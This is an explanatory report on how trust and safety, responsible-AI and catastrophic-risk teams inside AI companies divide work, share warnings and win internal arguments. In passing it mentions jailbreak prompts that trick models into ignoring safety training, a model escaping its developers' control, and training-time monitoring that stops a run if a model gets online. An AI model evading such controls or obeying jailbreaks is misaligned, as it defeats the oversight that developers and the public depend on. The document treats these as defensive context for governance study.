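# Coordination between catastrophic-risk, responsible-AI and trust and safety teams inside AI companies

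## What the three kinds of team do and where they came from

Companies that build large AI models employ several teams to keep those models from doing harm. A trust and safety team writes the rules for users, detects abuse and responds to harm on a live product. A responsible-AI team (some companies say AI ethics) works on fairness, transparency, accountability and social harm. A catastrophic-risk team tests for and limits severe, large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developers' control. These teams grew out of different professions, but they work on the same models, and one release can depend on all of them.

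Outsiders learn about the division of labour mostly from the companies' own pages, and also from press reports and the accounts of former staff. The companies' pages are decent evidence of the intended arrangement but much weaker evidence of what happens in a busy week before a launch.

### Trust and safety

Trust and safety is the oldest of the three fields inside technology companies. It developed on platforms that carry other people's posts, sales and messages. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a study based on workshops with 43 specialists, describes the field as reactive at first. Staff took down what users had flagged, or answered legal requests, after the harm had happened. More recently, the field has moved towards building safety into the design of products. Trust and safety teams work on problems such as child safety,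 election integrity, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism, and their staff include policy writers, moderators and threat analysts.

The characteristic tool is the perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image that lets a platform recognise the same image when someone uploads it again. Hashing works well when a limited stock of material keeps circulating, which was long true of child sexual abuse imagery. The American clearinghouse for such material received more than 20 million reports in 2024. A hash cannot match a new image, so platforms also rely on user reports and train classifiers, models that label content as likely to break a rule. Generative AI makes this weakness of hashing worse because it can produce new images in bulk.

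People who did trust and safety work at online platforms have brought that experience to AI companies. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Jacob Klein*.

### Responsible AI

Responsible-AI teams grew out of academic research on algorithmic fairness and AI ethics. Much of that research began with automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and face recognition, where a system could work well on average but badly for one group. Kelley and colleagues treat "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for work organised around the principles of fairness (reducing algorithmic bias), accountability (clear lines of responsibility) and transparency (making a model's decisions understandable to people). Staff work "upstream", trying to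 shape a system before it reaches anyone. They map social and ethical risks, improve the data a model learns from, and check whether a hate-speech filter treats groups unevenly. Machine-learning researchers do this alongside social scientists and policy specialists.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a typical test, in which staff send the model prompts that take opposing political viewpoints and score the paired answers for factuality, comprehensiveness, equivalency and consistency. They also ask about subjects such as jobs and healthcare to check whether mentioning a person's gender, race or religion biases the answer.

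Even the definitions overlap. Kelley and colleagues put defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) under responsible AI, although trust and safety teams pursue the kind of user who writes such prompts. Kelley and colleagues also point out that many trust and safety jobs resemble responsible-AI jobs.

### Catastrophic risk

The catastrophic-risk team grew out of alignment research and the testing of dangerous capabilities. *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford lecture (Stamos, 2026), defines alignment research as the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, even as the systems become more capable. Capability testing is meant to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, whatever its own tendencies. The staff are mostly machine-learning researchers, who bring in specialists for particular dangers. Before releasing GPT-4,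 OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and nuclear risk to attack the model and find its weaknesses, which is known as red teaming. Testers also run uplift tests, which measure how much further a person gets with the model than without it.

These teams work to frontier safety policies, in which companies publish rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR itself, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and dates the first policy to September 2023. OpenAI's first version, published that December, created a dedicated Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in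 May 2024, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025.

Under these policies, a company describes a threat, such as a novice building a known biological weapon with a model's help. It then defines the capability that would make the threat realistic, tests its models for that capability, and commits to protections once a model comes close. The last step is to halt deployment or development if the protections are not ready. METR found that all twelve policies cover safeguards on deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

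These documents began as voluntary promises, but the law now covers part of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet both sets of rules. It is used alongside the older Preparedness Framework, but the two define severe risk differently. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while Stamos puts the Preparedness Framework's threshold at thousands of deaths or more than $100 billion in economic damage. People at OpenAI therefore need to specify which document they are using when they call a risk "severe".

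The table compares the three kinds of team. The questions and time horizons follow Stamos, whose row for alignment is used here for catastrophic risk.

| | Trust and safety | Responsible AI | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | Users, accounts and content | Products and the groups they affect | Models and their capabilities |
| Asks | How are people misusing AI? | Is AI discriminating? | Will AI kill us? |
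| Time horizon | Immediate | Current systems | 4 to 25 years |
| Counts as success | Less abuse, found sooner, with few innocent users blocked | Comparable treatment across groups, and decisions that someone can explain and answer for | Good evidence that a model falls short of a dangerous threshold, or that its safeguards hold |

The long horizon in the last column no longer fits all of the catastrophic-risk team's work. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The teams also differ in how easily they can show success. A trust and safety team can count the accounts it bans, but a catastrophic-risk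 team succeeds when no catastrophe happens. The result would be the same if the danger had never existed, so the team's value is harder to prove to a finance department.

### One model, from training to daily use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the life of a general-purpose model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

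Work on safety starts with the training data. Classifiers remove child abuse material, hate content and text useful for building weapons, so this filtering concerns all three teams. Responsible-AI staff normally get involved at this point, because bias in the data is easier to deal with before the model has learned it. Trust and safety staff can join soon afterwards, if the company lets them. At Anthropic, they discuss which traits the model should have with the fine-tuning teams, who adjust its behaviour after the main training. Catastrophic-risk staff begin testing while training is still under way, since a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI, which does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage, trains its frontier models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has got online, the system pages the security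 staff and stops the training run.

Next, employees start using the model for real work. At OpenAI, the model can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which the company regards as a large change in risk. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use. Catastrophic-risk and security staff do most of the work at this stage. Trust and safety has few people to investigate because there are no outside users yet, but OpenAI already runs the classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it will use for the public.

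Then comes the launch review: the checks, and the decision, that precede a release. All three teams normally have findings to bring. Anthropic lists safety evaluations against its usage policy, risk assessments for weapons and cyber harm, and bias evaluations, a set that matches the three kinds of team fairly closely. Having a finding is different from having a decision right, the recognised authority to approve, delay or block something. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the company's leadership approves or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the process. So the expert group advises and the executives decide. (That version will not be the last: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way.)

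After release, trust and safety takes over most of the daily work. Anthropic's classifiers monitor conversations in real time, and the company can steer a response, stop it or close the account. Some abuse, such as an automated influence campaign, is visible only across many conversations, so staff also use hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns. OpenAI looks across accounts for cyber and biological misuse, attempts to copy its models, and misbehaviour by the models.

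The teams' work has become hard to separate. A trust and safety investigator may be the first to see someone attempt what a catastrophic-risk researcher described in a threat model a year earlier. For harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations and election interference, OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better defence than testing before it. Managing a risk on the catastrophic-risk list therefore depends largely on the kind of work that trust and safety teams do.

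### How the division varies between companies

Each company divides this work differently, and the team names are misleading if read literally. Anthropic's Safeguards team does much of what other companies split between several teams. It writes the usage policy, runs the evaluations for bias and for weapons risk, operates the classifiers and investigates abuse. Other groups research more distant dangers, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists two of these groups, the Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science. Research and enforcement also overlap. In 2025 Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team to study both misuse by people and misalignment in models, working closely with the staff who run the live defences.

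Google spreads the work over a much larger company and calls nearly all of it responsible AI. The label covers child safety, the testing of AI agents and the company's frontier safety policy. Laurie Richardson, who runs trust and safety at Google, and Helen King, who runs responsibility at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, both signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), which announced the company's latest report. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves the release of models, while the many applications built on those models go through central expert risk reviews and other forums. Information about a danger that arises only when a model is used in a particular product therefore has to pass between the two processes.

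OpenAI's documents give the most prominence to catastrophic risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. No head of trust and safety or responsible AI appears under that title. The list also includes several people from outside the three teams. Security staff guard the model and its surroundings, lawyers decide what the company must report, and policy staff deal with governments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but the company replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

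An organisation chart is a better guide to a team's influence than the team's name, provided it shows the reporting line, the chain of managers through whom the team gets its budget, priorities and access to top executives. Two teams with the same title can have very different influence if one reports to the head of a product and the other to the chief executive.

The frontier safety policies vary in the same way. Most cover only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Cohere's also covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, according to METR, and NVIDIA's lists unlawful discrimination at scale. Stamos puts OpenAI's testing for cyber and weapons risks under misuse, in the same column as trust and safety. All of these choices are defensible, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is both breaking the rules and posing a potential catastrophic risk.

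### Failures of information and failures of authority

When the work is divided this way, coordination can fail in two ways. In a failure of information, someone in the company knows about a problem, but the people who need to know do not. In a failure of authority, the people who need to know are aware of the problem, but knowing about it does not affect their decisions.

Neither failure occurred when Anthropic was preparing to launch a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. The company found in its evaluations that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. The testers' finding reached people who could act on it, and Anthropic says it built new detection methods before the launch, along with the option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

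Now alter the story. The testers write up the spam problem in a document that the enforcement staff never open, because they use a different system and a different word for it. The tool launches without the new defences, and everyone involved acted reasonably on what they knew. That is a failure of information, and the ground for it is well prepared: François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of AI practitioners, describe differences in terminology and persistent organisational and cultural silos between trust and safety and responsible AI. (They were writing about the two fields at large, not about the inside of any one company.)

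Suppose instead that the enforcement staff read the document, agree with it and ask for three more weeks. The executive who owns the launch date reads it too, and ships on time. Everyone had the information, so better channels, such as a shared database or a weekly meeting, would have improved the records without changing the outcome. The enforcement staff needed the authority to delay the launch, or a reporting line to someone who had that authority and was willing to use it.

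Launches involve trade-offs, and an executive may weigh a warning properly and still go ahead, so an overruled warning is not always a failure of authority. The fair test is whether the finding could have changed the decision, which is hard to judge from outside the company and sometimes hard from inside. The two failures also reinforce each other, since people who expect to lose the argument have less reason to write the memo. In all of these cases, the public sees only a product with a known flaw. Telling them apart requires a dated record of who received the finding, who had the power to act on it, and what reason they gave for their choice.

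## Finding the risks that fall between teams

Information failures are easier to find before an incident than to reconstruct afterward. Many start when one team assumes that another is watching. A company can find many of these gaps by listing its risks and writing down who handles each one.

### Drawing the ownership map

The list can start from the company's existing frontier safety policy, usage policy, bias evaluations and incident log. Whoever compiles it should compare the three teams' lists before merging them, because teams may use different names for the same risk or the same name for different risks.

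Teams fill these lists with the risks they work on, so a risk that nobody works on will probably be missing from all of them. François and colleagues, who built their own list from published classifications of AI harm, warned that such classifications probably overrepresent developers' views. They discuss omissions including failures of immature products, such as transcription tools that invent text in medical records, and harm to people who never use a system but are affected by its decisions. Complaints and lawsuits are a better source for risks like these. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) treats lawsuits as early warnings and points to the cases over companion chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

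The next step is to name, for each risk, who detects it (notices that it exists or that a case has occurred), who assesses it (judges how bad it is), who mitigates it (changes the model, the product or the rules) and who monitors it (checks that the change still works). Names of people are best, because if an entry is only "policy team", every member of that team can assume a colleague has the job.

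Here is part of a map for an invented company, with team names standing in for people.

| Risk | Detects | Assesses | Mitigates | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice gets help with a known pathogen | Trust and safety | Catastrophic risk | Trust and safety; catastrophic risk | Trust and safety |
| A filter blocks harmless questions from some groups | Responsible AI | Responsible AI | Trust and safety | Nobody |
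| A model shifts users' political views over long conversations | Nobody | Responsible AI | Model training staff | Nobody |
| People misuse a product that an outside developer built on the model | Trust and safety | Nobody | The outside developer | Nobody |

The last step is to mark the cells with no owner and those with more than one. Having two teams look for the same abuse takes little extra effort and protects against one of them missing it. Shared ownership is riskier in the mitigation column, since each team can wait for the other to act, or one may loosen a filter the week after the other tightened it.

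François and colleagues published a model for such a map in their proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco. Their tables cover tools, while a company's map would cover people, but the same layout would work. Each hazard has a row, each stage from training data to monitoring has a column, and a separate row lists gaps. For child safety, François and colleagues found no open benchmark for testing a model and few tools for monitoring one. For bias, they listed datasets and evaluations but left the cells for model tuning, filtering and monitoring empty.

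An empty cell may mean that the people filling in the table missed something, rather than that there is a gap. Filled cells need checking too. A simple way is to ask each named owner, separately, what they last did about the risk, since anyone surprised by the question doesn't own the risk in practice.

### Structural secrecy

The map shows where the gaps are, but not why competent people leave them open. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered one explanation in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps information from people, even when nobody is hiding anything. Psych Safety's summary of her work lists its elements as the division of labour, segmented information, and silos between work groups and up the hierarchy. An engineer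 who works on one component writes for others who work on it, and people elsewhere never learn that there was something to ask about.

Secrecy can make this worse. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), an American patient-safety service's note on Vaughan's 1996 book, mentions both knowledge scattered across silos and a tendency towards secrecy within them.

Besides structural secrecy, Vaughan's account covered schedule pressure and the "normalisation of deviance", in which engineers gradually came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-ring seals because earlier flights had survived it. The same factors were found again after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. One chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) opens with the question of why managers decided that a foam strike was no threat to the flight despite their engineers' concerns,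 which is a question about authority as much as information. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

Applying the idea to AI companies is an analogy, but a useful one, because it changes the remedy. A manager could tell people to stop hoarding information, but if the structure is at fault, staff may already be sharing openly, and the company has to change who receives which information.

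### Six causes of silence

The causes below often occur together, but they need different repairs. (Competition for budgets gives teams a further reason to hold back.)

**Different words for harm.** "Safety" has several meanings. François and colleagues note that some AI researchers use it for preventing accidents and others for alignment, while in fields such as healthcare and energy it means, more broadly, the absence of harm to people or the environment. People also use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably, although a hazard is a source of harm, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Datasets labeled with different terms are hard to combine until someone relabels them, which can be expensive. A glossary that lists each team's terms side by side is an inexpensive first step.

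Teams may be studying different versions of the same model. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses and has the best available tools attached. Ordinary customers never use that version, so one team can report that the model gives dangerous help while another reports that no user has obtained any, and both can be right. When another company builds a product by connecting directly to the model, many of the safeguards in the developer's own app may also be absent, as Strauss and colleagues point out. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic's privacy-protecting tool for analysing conversations covered only app users.

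User conversations, incident reports, training data and test results often sit in different systems with different permissions. Some barriers to sharing them are legal. François and colleagues found that datasets of child sexual abuse material are hard to share because the law restricts its possession. A researcher testing whether a model can produce such material therefore can't simply use the enforcement team's examples.

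**Secrecy around hazardous information.** Staff who test for biological or cyber dangers have good reasons to limit who reads the results. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the tests and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. The rule is sensible, but employees can use it only if they know there is something to request, and structural secrecy keeps them from knowing.

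A trust and safety analyst has a queue to clear today and reasons mostly from past cases, while a catastrophic-risk researcher may be working on a harm that has never happened. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but says that new kinds of severe harm may need safeguards before anyone has suffered them. A lack of past cases, which is good news to the analyst, therefore gives the researcher almost no evidence that the risk is low.

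Risks can fall between teams because their staff trained in different fields and learned from different colleagues. Most of the direct testimony about poor communication concerns this cause.

### What practitioners reported

In July 2024, TrustCon, the annual conference of the trust and safety profession, held a session called "Trust & Safety x Responsible AI: Bridging the Gap". Agustina Callegari of the World Economic Forum described it in *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*. According to Callegari, Dave Willner, a fellow at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, thought the two communities had become better connected but still saw significant misalignment and gaps in their safety practices. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, contrasted the large amount of research on AI safety with the limited practical experience of how people could exploit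 AI products to cause harm.

Callegari gives more concrete examples. AI staff who assemble datasets may not know the established procedures for handling illegal content, and machine-learning engineers may never have written policy or dealt with regulators. A trust and safety team could quickly supply both kinds of knowledge if asked.

The Columbia Convening, which drew more than 45 experts and practitioners, reached a similar view. Besides differences in terminology and organisational silos, François and colleagues blamed educational silos and different frameworks for describing harm and risk.

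This evidence is expert testimony. Nobody at either event measured how many warnings failed to reach the right people, or compared companies with more and less contact between teams. People who attend a session on bridging a gap probably already believe the gap exists, and the Columbia group focused mainly on openly available models. Both groups also described whole professions, which may be further apart than two departments that share an office.

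Other practitioners disagree about how wide the gap is. Vykhrest (2025), a former trust and safety director, writes in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that the communities often hold separate conversations, and that the quarrel between so-called AI doomers and AI ethicists has deepened the split. Yet Vykhrest credits Anthropic and OpenAI with bringing subject experts into their internal safety teams. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* calls the fields "often-siloed" but says working-level practitioners are deeply engaged with each other, citing the AI sessions at TrustCon. These accounts are reason enough to look for gaps in a particular company, but they aren't a basis for estimating how many there are.

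### Persuasion, a risk that changed hands

Persuasion, the capacity of a model to change what people believe or do, is a publicly documented example of a risk moving from one owner to another. According to AGORA, it was one of four categories OpenAI tracked in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons threats and model autonomy. OpenAI removed it from the second version, dated April 15, 2025, and wrote in the change log, "Going forward we will handle risks related to persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework."

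The company said the work would continue in three places: its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the same three, but describes the political rule as "restricting" such use instead of using the framework's word, "prohibitions".

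The new version had five criteria for tracking a capability. The path to severe harm must be plausible, tests must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must reach the framework's high threshold for severity. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce it without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit, citing the definition of severe harm. Persuasion also seems to fit the last two criteria poorly, since people ran influence campaigns long before chatbots and propaganda usually works slowly.

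There is a decent case for the change. A framework that can stop a launch needs thresholds that staff can test, and a short list of risks keeps attention on the worst dangers. Influence operations are easier to catch after release than in tests before it. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion no longer had even the lesser status of a Research Category, which OpenAI created for capabilities that need more study before it can track them. Mowshowitz wrote that including persuasion had been one of the strengths of the framework's first version and that similar frameworks elsewhere left it out. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more cautious, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat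 persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter or fold it into its existing guidelines, and that the effect in areas such as politics remained to be seen.

The ownership map helps here because it separates how important a risk is from who does the work. Misuse investigators can detect and monitor organised campaigns, and the staff who train models can mitigate the problem by following the Model Spec. Assessment is harder to assign. OpenAI said that it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, but after April 2025 the framework had no level of persuasiveness that would trigger a decision about a launch. Two of the three destinations are also documents, so someone still has to watch for problems. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the text. Misuse investigators also won't find much when a model gradually shifts the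 opinions of willing users, since no user has done anything wrong.

Little published research covers the risks that fall between teams. Strauss and colleagues examined safety papers from five large AI companies and found that only 4% dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects that included persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The figure is rough because it comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, and companies may do more work than they publish.

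Google DeepMind assigned responsibility for much the same danger to a different part of the organisation. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that the company had added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its frontier safety policy. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, when that misuse could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale.

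Harmful manipulation has since returned to one of OpenAI's lists, as one of the four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28. OpenAI set out three capability tiers for each of the other risks but has none so far for manipulation, and it calls its approach there exploratory. Besides rewriting the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in practice, but a map with the entry "persuasion: see Model Spec" would still need checking after each of these revisions.

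OpenAI made a defensible choice of priorities when it dropped the category in 2025. The weak point was the hand-off, because OpenAI published where the work would go but not who would judge whether the risk had grown.

### One user, as each team sees them

Suppose one person asks a chatbot 40 questions about a pathogen over three weeks. The model refuses 12 and answers the other 28, which look like ordinary microbiology.

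Trust and safety staff see the account. They know about the 12 refusals, and that the user reworded several of the questions and tried again. The user could be an attacker or a persistent student. The normal response is a warning or a ban. Few reviewers could judge whether the 28 answers add up to something dangerous, and they may not read those answers, since the filter didn't flag them.

A biologist on the catastrophic-risk team could judge it. OpenAI's tests follow five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and a biologist who read the 28 answered questions in order might notice them moving from one stage to the next. The biologist also knows from testing that the newest model is much better than the last at solving laboratory problems. But the biologist works with test results and doesn't know about this user.

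Responsible-AI staff have statistics showing that the filter refuses harmless science questions in Portuguese twice as often as in English, but they see neither the account nor the biology. They are preparing a request to loosen the filter, which is reasonable on their evidence. Because the user writes in Portuguese, the team also has the best reason to think that some of the 12 refusals were mistakes.

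Each fact changes the meaning of the others. If the refusals were mostly errors, the rewording looks innocent. If the answered questions follow the stages of a weapons project, the rewording looks much worse, and loosening the filter this week would be a bad idea. A reviewer who bans the account on day four may close the case without anyone learning which answers got through, and the user can open another account.

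### How a warning gets lost on the way

For this case to change a safeguard, the warning has to pass from the filter to a reviewer, from the reviewer to an investigator, from the investigator to the biologist, and from the biologist to an engineer who can alter the filter. That makes four hand-offs. Suppose each works 80% of the time. The chance that the warning arrives is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

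If a warning has to pass through four people to reach an engineer, and each could truthfully report passing on 80% of the warnings they receive, about 59 in 100 warnings never reach the engineer. The 80% is an illustration, since no AI company has published such a figure.

The calculation assumes that hand-offs are independent, meaning that the chance of success at one is the same whatever happened at the others. This is unlikely in practice, because some warnings are alarming and others are faint. If half of all warnings are alarming and get through each hand-off 95% of the time, and the other half are faint and get through 65% of the time, the average at the first hand-off is still 80%. But about 81% of the alarming warnings get through all the hand-offs, compared with only 18% of the faint ones. The overall rate rises to about 50%, but this is not necessarily an improvement, because early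 signs of a new danger tend to be faint.

Warnings can also lose detail each time someone passes them on. If the success rate falls from 80% at the first handoff to 75%, 70% and then 65% at the next three, because each recipient gets a less detailed version, only 27% of warnings reach the last recipient.

Under the simple assumption, removing two of the four hand-offs raises the arrival rate from 41% to 64%. A second, fully separate route of the same length does about as well, at 65%, but it creates more messages for people to read. Improving every hand-off to 95% brings the rate to 81%, which is better still and probably much harder. A company that has drawn its map can count the hand-offs for each serious risk and start with the longest chain. (Which warnings must move up, and how fast, is a matter for escalation rules.)

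### Sharing a warning without its hazardous detail

Opening every file to everyone would be the wrong way to solve these problems. In the pathogen case, the full record of the model's answers may be the most dangerous document the company holds, and every copy could leak. The user may be innocent and has a claim to privacy. Abusers who learn how a detection rule works can avoid it. Some nuclear information is classified, and OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting.

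But teams often restrict everything near the dangerous details as well as the details themselves. Another team mostly needs to know that there is a problem, how severe it is and what to do, and sharing this is rarely hazardous. One remedy is to split each warning into an open page and a restricted annex. For our user, the open page could read: "A user repeatedly tried to get help with a biological agent, and the filter missed some of the attempts. Keep the logs, and do not loosen the biology filter until the named specialist has reviewed the case." This would not help an attacker make anything. A shared scale also helps, because teams can use an agreed label to convey how serious a capability is without describing it.

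Teams can also share a detector without sharing the examples behind it. Trust and safety teams have done this for years by exchanging hashes instead of images. By early 2024, an industry body that fights terrorist content online held more than 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 distinct items, according to Kelley and colleagues. Hashes can't recognise newly written text, but biologists could train a classifier on restricted examples and let enforcement staff run it. The staff would see which accounts it flagged without reading the examples.

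Where no detector exists, enforcement staff can send a small batch of conversations to a specialist who is allowed to read the restricted findings, and the specialist replies with a judgement and a deadline. This is slow and depends on a few people, so every annex needs at least two named readers who can act on it. Someone outside the team should also check from time to time what remains restricted, because a restriction meant for dangerous results can easily be used to hide embarrassing ones.

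## Why safety and ethics teams lose internal arguments

Even when a warning gets through every hand-off, the people who raised it still have to win an argument about whether to act on it. Acting on it may require someone to delay a launch or give up several engineers or a share of the company's computing power, and that person usually has targets to meet. Political scientists have studied similar disputes inside governments for decades, and one of their models applies fairly well to companies.

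### Decisions as bargains

Graham Allison, an American political scientist, set out the bureaucratic politics model in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy's advisers headed different departments, knew different things and worried about different outcomes, and American policy came partly out of the bargaining among them. People often explain a government's actions as if it were one person choosing the best way to reach a goal, which Allison argued leaves out much of what happened in the crisis.

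Applying it means asking who takes part in a decision, what each person wants, what power each one has, and which procedure the decision must pass through. What people want depends heavily on their jobs, hence the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". Power can come from formal authority, control over the staff who will do the work, information the others lack, or easy access to the person at the top. The outcome may be one that none of the participants would have chosen alone.

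*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes a bargain of this kind at a company that was releasing a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs that it expected people to misuse, but the product team saw the same function as an exciting feature to sell. After negotiating, the product team kept the function and accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system. The restrictions went where the product team would accept them, which may not be where they would have prevented the most harm.

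Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that Allison's model understates presidents' responsibility, since they choose their advisers and decide whose arguments to hear. The objection applies even more strongly to a chief executive, who can also abolish a department. Bargaining helps explain how ordinary disputes turn out, but the person in charge sets the terms and can change them.

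### Who the researchers interviewed

Most of the evidence on these bargains inside technology companies comes from interviews with responsible-AI staff. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 of them, from eight companies in the United States, for 30 to 60 minutes each between February and July 2023. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell to businesses. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, personal contacts and referrals, and left out legal and policy staff.

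For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. Ten worked at technology companies and the others at universities or on government projects, and more than half had done this work for less than a year.

Neither group is a random sample, and people with a grievance may be more willing to give an interview. The two studies are still useful because the interviewees describe specific disputes in detail, and similar disputes turn up in two very different countries.

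### Launch dates and performance targets

Ali and colleagues (2023) call responsible-AI staff "ethics entrepreneurs", meaning employees who try to establish new practices without much formal power. In Ren and colleagues' summary of the work, these employees face three obstacles: launches take priority over ethics, ethics is hard to express in the numbers companies use to set goals, and reorganisations break up the working relationships the staff depend on.

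When a launch date is fixed, safety and ethics teams can lose an argument before it starts. Ahlawat and colleagues describe an applied scientist who was brought in for a high-priority launch, given three months, and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." They report that the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so the company's inexperience does not explain the remark.

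Ethics staff in the American study also wanted to plan much further ahead than product teams, which typically worked towards goals two weeks to three months away. A fix that takes six months never fits into the current plan, so managers can keep postponing it without ever rejecting it. One product manager said some teams kept their release dates secret, so ethics staff couldn't tell how long they had to negotiate. Teams in a hurry also prefer quick patches. One company introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list then broke other systems.

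Late testing makes findings harder to act on. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. One team testing an AI system for weather prediction got into the system behind it and paused the sensors. The defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix the weakness. According to one of the testers, leaders were furious and ordered them to stop the attacks because they wanted the blue team to win. The leaders apparently didn't dispute the finding but objected to the trouble it would cause at that stage.

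Performance targets are a more permanent disadvantage for teams that succeed when harm doesn't happen. A product manager can promise that a feature will raise sales or usage by a certain amount this quarter. But one American interviewee said the case for ethics work was "not the same as saying this can contribute 20% to our main goal metric".

Some teams have tried to get round this by agreeing joint targets with product staff, or by adding fairness measures to the software that companies use to compare two versions of a product on live users, so that engineers see the fairness result beside the business result. One employee whose team had done this said that getting people to act on the measure was a separate problem from getting it included. Engineers now had the information, but the team still lacked the authority to make them act on it.

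### Headcount and access to executives

Safety staff are usually outnumbered. On one Chinese government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An interviewee described social pressure from the larger group and a boss who hinted that the testers should not be too harsh. A smaller team can do less testing, and it is also at a disadvantage in arguments because the side with more engineers can say what is feasible and how long it would take.

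Ethics teams also need access to people. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, no rule required product teams to share their plans, so the ethics staff had to build relationships one by one, sometimes outside their job descriptions. Teams that cooperated often did so because a member cared about fairness and had time to spare, neither of which reliably indicates where the risks are greatest. One product team did not give the ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what customers used, so the staff wrote their own scripts to collect the system's answers.

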